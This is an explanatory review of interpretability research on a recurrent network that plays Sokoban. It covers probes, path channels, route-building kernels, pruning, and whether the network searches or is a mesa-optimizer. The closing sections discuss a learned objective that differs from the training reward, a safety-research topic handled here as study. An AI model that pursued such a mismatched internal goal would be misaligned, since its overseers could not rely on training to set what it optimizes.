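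The behavioural tests cannot settle this. They are good evidence that the network benefits from extra time and that much of its pacing provides that time, but a sufficiently elaborate set of rules could produce the same behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues later claimed in their 2025 paper that the network is a mesa-optimizer after all, based on what they found in its activations and weights.

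## Where is the network's plan, how is it built, and is this search?

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions represented inside the network. They define search as an algorithm that generates many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A network could hold a plan without searching for it, so their first step was to find the plan.

### Probes for future moves

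Thomas Bush and colleagues developed the probes for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. One of those colleagues, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, also worked on FAR.AI's study. Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, an eighth as many as FAR.AI used.

Each probe reads the activation at one square of the board. The box-direction probe predicts which way a box will next leave that square: up, down, left, right or never. The agent-direction probe makes a similar prediction for the player. A probe that reads only one square cannot work out a route across the board, so the network must have already computed the route. Probes that Bush and colleagues trained on the picture of the board instead of the activations did far worse.

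The predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. In FAR.AI's network, the box-direction probe has an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent-direction probe has one of 72.3%.

To find out whether the network uses this information, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activation *h* just enough for the probe *p* to reach a chosen score *a*:

*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, *a* − *h · p*) / |*p*|²

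Suppose *p* is (3, 4), *h* is (1, 0.5) and *a* is 10. The probe's score is 3 + 2 = 5, which is 5 below *a*. Since |*p*|² is 25, the formula adds 5/25, or a fifth, of *p*. This gives *h*′ = (1.6, 1.3), and the new score is 4.8 + 5.2 = 10. A simpler method, adding the same multiple of *p* every time, made the network move at random.

With the box-direction probe, the network followed the edit 49.3% of the time on average and 82.5% in the best case. (The October 2024 version of the paper gives 43.7% and 77.8%.) With the agent-direction probe, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The best case counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The researchers use this measure because, they say, the network resists edits that would obviously ruin the level, such as pushing a box against a wall that it can never leave. This is a reasonable choice, but it makes 82.5% a generous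 figure.

Bush and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They built 200 levels to test the player's path and another 200 to test a box's path, each with a short route and a long one. They then edited the activations to make the network take the long route. Edits to the player's path worked 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, while edits to a box's path worked 56% to 81% of the time. The choice of levels probably explains much of the difference. In their levels for the player's path, the player has to walk to a distant part of the board before it can push anything. FAR.AI made its edits throughout ordinary games, including while the player was pushing a box. In a small level that tested only the player's path, FAR.AI's agent-direction edits worked too. The box routes seem to come first, and the player's path seems to matter mainly between pushes.

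These experiments are strong evidence of a plan that affects behaviour, but weak evidence of search. FAR.AI's ResNet also has a plan, which a box-direction probe reads with an F1 score of 84.5%. The ResNet has no memory between moves, so it computes the plan from scratch at every move. By contrast, both teams found that the recurrent network's plan improves over several thinking steps.

### Larger boards

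The network's output layers work only on 10 by 10 boards, but the recurrent layers before them apply the same weights at every square and can run on a board of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output layers, which have about 0.8 million weights, with a simple readout of the next move. A readout with 135 weights chooses the same move as the original layers 77.9% of the time.

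With the new readout, the network solved 59 of 480 levels with both sides longer than 10 squares. That is only about 12%, but people designed these levels, often with more boxes than the four it had trained on. The network did well on sets of easy levels and solved nothing in several sets that the researchers also found hard. Its success on some larger levels shows that the recurrent layers have learned something more general than routes for one size of board.

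The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last recurrent layer and found features that fired before a move up, down, left or right. They then noticed that single channels of the network, each a grid with one value per square of the board, already carried the same signals more accurately. Averaged over the four directions, the channels had an F1 score of 89.3%, compared with 83.4% for the autoencoder's features. The two were about equal for the positions of the targets. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate features that share neurons, but these features were already separate.

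### Path channels

The next paper, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), therefore studies the channels directly. It inspects all 96 channels, 32 in each of the three layers, and labels 75 of them. This is the June 2025 version of the paper that appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

| Channels | Number | What they represent | Success of edits |
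| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will leave a square | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several directions of movement together | – |
| Next action, at the player | 4 | The next move, marked on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, whole board | 4 | The next move, marked on every square | 99.7% |
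| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown | – |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If the "box right" channel is high at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. A route is a chain of such squares, each pointing to the next.

The last column shows how often editing a channel based on its label changed the network's move as intended. The scores for box and agent movement are higher than the probes' best-case scores of 82.5% and 20.7%. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are less surprising, because the output layers read the move from them. Editing the agent-movement channels works only about half the time, which Taufeeque and colleagues attribute to the test including steps where the agent is pushing a box.

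Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The short-term channel holds the first push while the long-term channel holds the second, which moves into the short-term channel once the first push is over.

### How the network builds a route

If a box's target lies below it and to the right, with nothing in between, the network can push the box along two equally long routes: down and then right, or right and then down.

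The layers that encode the picture start both routes by raising the path channels on a few squares leading away from the box and a few leading into the target. Short pieces of both routes are already visible during the network's first move.

Kernels then lengthen the pieces. A kernel is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3, that lets one channel's values affect another channel, or the same channel at a later stage. Straight extension kernels copy a high value one square further in the channel's own direction, so a high "box down" value at one square raises the "box down" value at the square below. Other kernels work backwards from the target. Turning kernels pass activation between directions, for example from "box down" to "box right". Their weights are smaller than those of the straight extension kernels, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

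Targets and obstacles stop the extension. On their own, the kernels would extend a route past its target or into a wall, but the encoder and the entity channels cancel this by adding negative values at those squares.

Negative values also prune routes that lead nowhere. In one 20 by 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target passes a junction, runs into a wall, turns, and runs into another wall. A negative value appears at the second wall, and the extension kernels spread it back along the route. The route fades back to the junction, where a different branch takes over and leads to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the value at the wall positive, the dead end did not fade, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented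 the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values have other uses in those channels.

In the example with two equal routes, both reach the target, so neither needs pruning, and "box down" and "box right" are both high on the box's square. The short-term channels choose between them through a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which each direction suppresses the others on the same square. "Box down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly, so it wins during the second move, and the other route disappears. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

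The network then turns the box's route into moves for the player. It copies the route into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square so that the player stands behind the box. Similar kernels find a path from the player to the box, and the next-action channels pick out the first move. As the player and boxes move, their new positions erase the finished part of the plan.

This account also explains why the network fails on some larger boards. Activation fades as a route gets longer, and on a 10 by 10 board routes never needed to be very long. On levels where the player must push boxes through zigzag lanes, the original network succeeds only up to 15 by 15. After the researchers multiplied the weights of the recurrent kernels by 1.2, it solved these levels up to 25 by 25. They predicted this repair from the mechanism, which is good evidence that they understand this part of it. But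 with a factor of 1.4 on a 40 by 40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and the rest of the activations became chaotic.

### How much does this explain?

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of a group of channels at each step. They replaced the values in that memory with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with a blank memory. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Group size explains only part of the gap, since erasing 37 random path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

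The same structure appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for box or player movement in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had similar extension kernels, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels are imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% against labels assigned by hand, but the mechanism is clearly not specific to one training run. It is less clear how far it extends beyond this design. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, though the Pac-Man network seems to plan only forwards.

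The importance of the 21 unlabelled channels is unclear. In the main text of the June 2025 version, Taufeeque and colleagues write that some of these channels are sometimes important and seem to matter on harder levels, but in an appendix table they describe the unlabelled channels as not very useful.

A bigger gap is the order in which the network moves the boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, pushes another, and then returns to the first, and the researchers cannot explain how or when it switches. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the player by one square, can also change the plan.

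In Sokoban, choosing the order in which to push the boxes is often the hard part. In the level where six thinking steps made the network push box A before box C, for example, each box has an easy route on its own. The kernels account for how extra time helps the network find a long route for one box, but not yet for how it helps the network avoid blocking one box with another.

### Is it search?

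The researchers have changed their answer several times. In October 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" a search algorithm, although they could not rule out rules of thumb. They based this mainly on the network's behaviour, such as pacing and the benefit of thinking steps. Their probes had found neither several plans held at once nor values for choosing between them, and they acknowledged that this part of the work provided very little evidence of search. By their own definition, they had shown that the network has a plan, but not that it searches. In the May 2025 version, they doubted, with low confidence, that the network performs explicit search, which is more consistent with the probe results.

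A month later, *Interpreting learned search* supplied some of what had been missing. Two routes for the same box can be active together, so the network represents alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the kernels to a transition model, which specifies what each action leads to, and the strength of the path channels to a value function, which scores how good a plan is. They also likened the whole process to bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet. Bush and colleagues had already suggested this based on how their probes' arrows grew.

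The comparison with bidirectional search holds up well, but one of the paper's own experiments casts doubt on the value function. The researchers gave a box two routes to its target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They wrote both into the network's starting activations, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, because that route arrived with a higher activation. When the researchers left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short one.

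So the strength of a route depends on whether it is blocked and how soon it connects, not on how many moves it takes. The network still usually finds short routes, because routes grow about one square at a time and short ones tend to connect first. It evaluates plans by their predicted outcomes only in the limited sense that it favors a route that connects over one that runs into a wall.

The definition may be too strict here. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, also extends many routes one step at a time and stops at the first one to reach the goal, without scoring complete plans against each other.

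The network resembles classical search less in how it represents the game. A conventional Sokoban solver keeps track of the whole board, so it can plan for box B from the position that results from moving box A. The network plans for each box separately. This may explain why, in the level mentioned earlier, it keeps swapping two boxes on one target. Taufeeque and colleagues liken that failure to Sussman's anomaly, a known weakness of planners that complete one goal at a time, which struggle when the steps for different goals need to alternate. But such failures are rare, so something in the network usually coordinates the boxes.

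The final abstract is more cautious. Taufeeque and colleagues now call the process a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" and describe the kernels as part of a transition model and the pruning as a form of backtracking. The abstract does not mention a value function, but an appendix to the final version still includes one among the four components of a search algorithm that it matches to parts of the network. "Planning-like" is probably the best description so far. The network searches, in a fairly ordinary sense, for routes for individual boxes, but nobody has shown that it searches over solutions to the whole level.

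### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues are bolder about mesa-optimization, writing that their work settles whether a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment can exist, and that they present one. In their slides for ICLR 2026, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues again call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, while describing what they found as "sort of a value function".

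Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal search and an objective, explicitly represented inside the network, that the search uses to score its options. The network arguably meets the search requirement for single boxes, but the explicit objective is harder to establish.

The best candidate for an internal objective is the strength of the path channels, since it determines which route survives. Unlike the training reward, which penalises every move, it does not depend on a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues see this as a harmless mismatch between the goal the network learned and the goal it was trained on, a possibility described in the theory of mesa-optimization.

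But the same finding can count against their claim. The network tends to take short routes because of how its kernels spread activation, not because it stores a preference for saving moves. Its tendency to push boxes onto targets might arise the same way, and then the network would have no explicit objective to compare with the reward. A separate output does estimate future reward, but it is used in training and does not choose the moves. The researchers think this estimate mostly counts the squares on the planned path. When they probed for it square by square, they found no sign of separate values for competing plans.

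A more direct test would be to change the goal by marking an empty square in the target channels. If the network then planned a route there and pushed a box to it, researchers could at least point to where the goal is stored and show that the network plans toward it.

Even then, the label might mean little. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier FAR.AI post, studied a network that solves mazes by marking dead ends and working back from them until only the correct path is left. The post calls the network "technically" a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points, but considers its goals too limited for it to be much use in studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network is more complex and chooses its own actions, but its goals are also narrow, since it always pushes boxes onto targets, wherever they are. A commenter on the 2024 forum post by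 Taufeeque and colleagues made the related point that a network can appear to plan and optimize without behaving like a utility maximizer, a system that consistently pursues whatever scores highest by its own measure.
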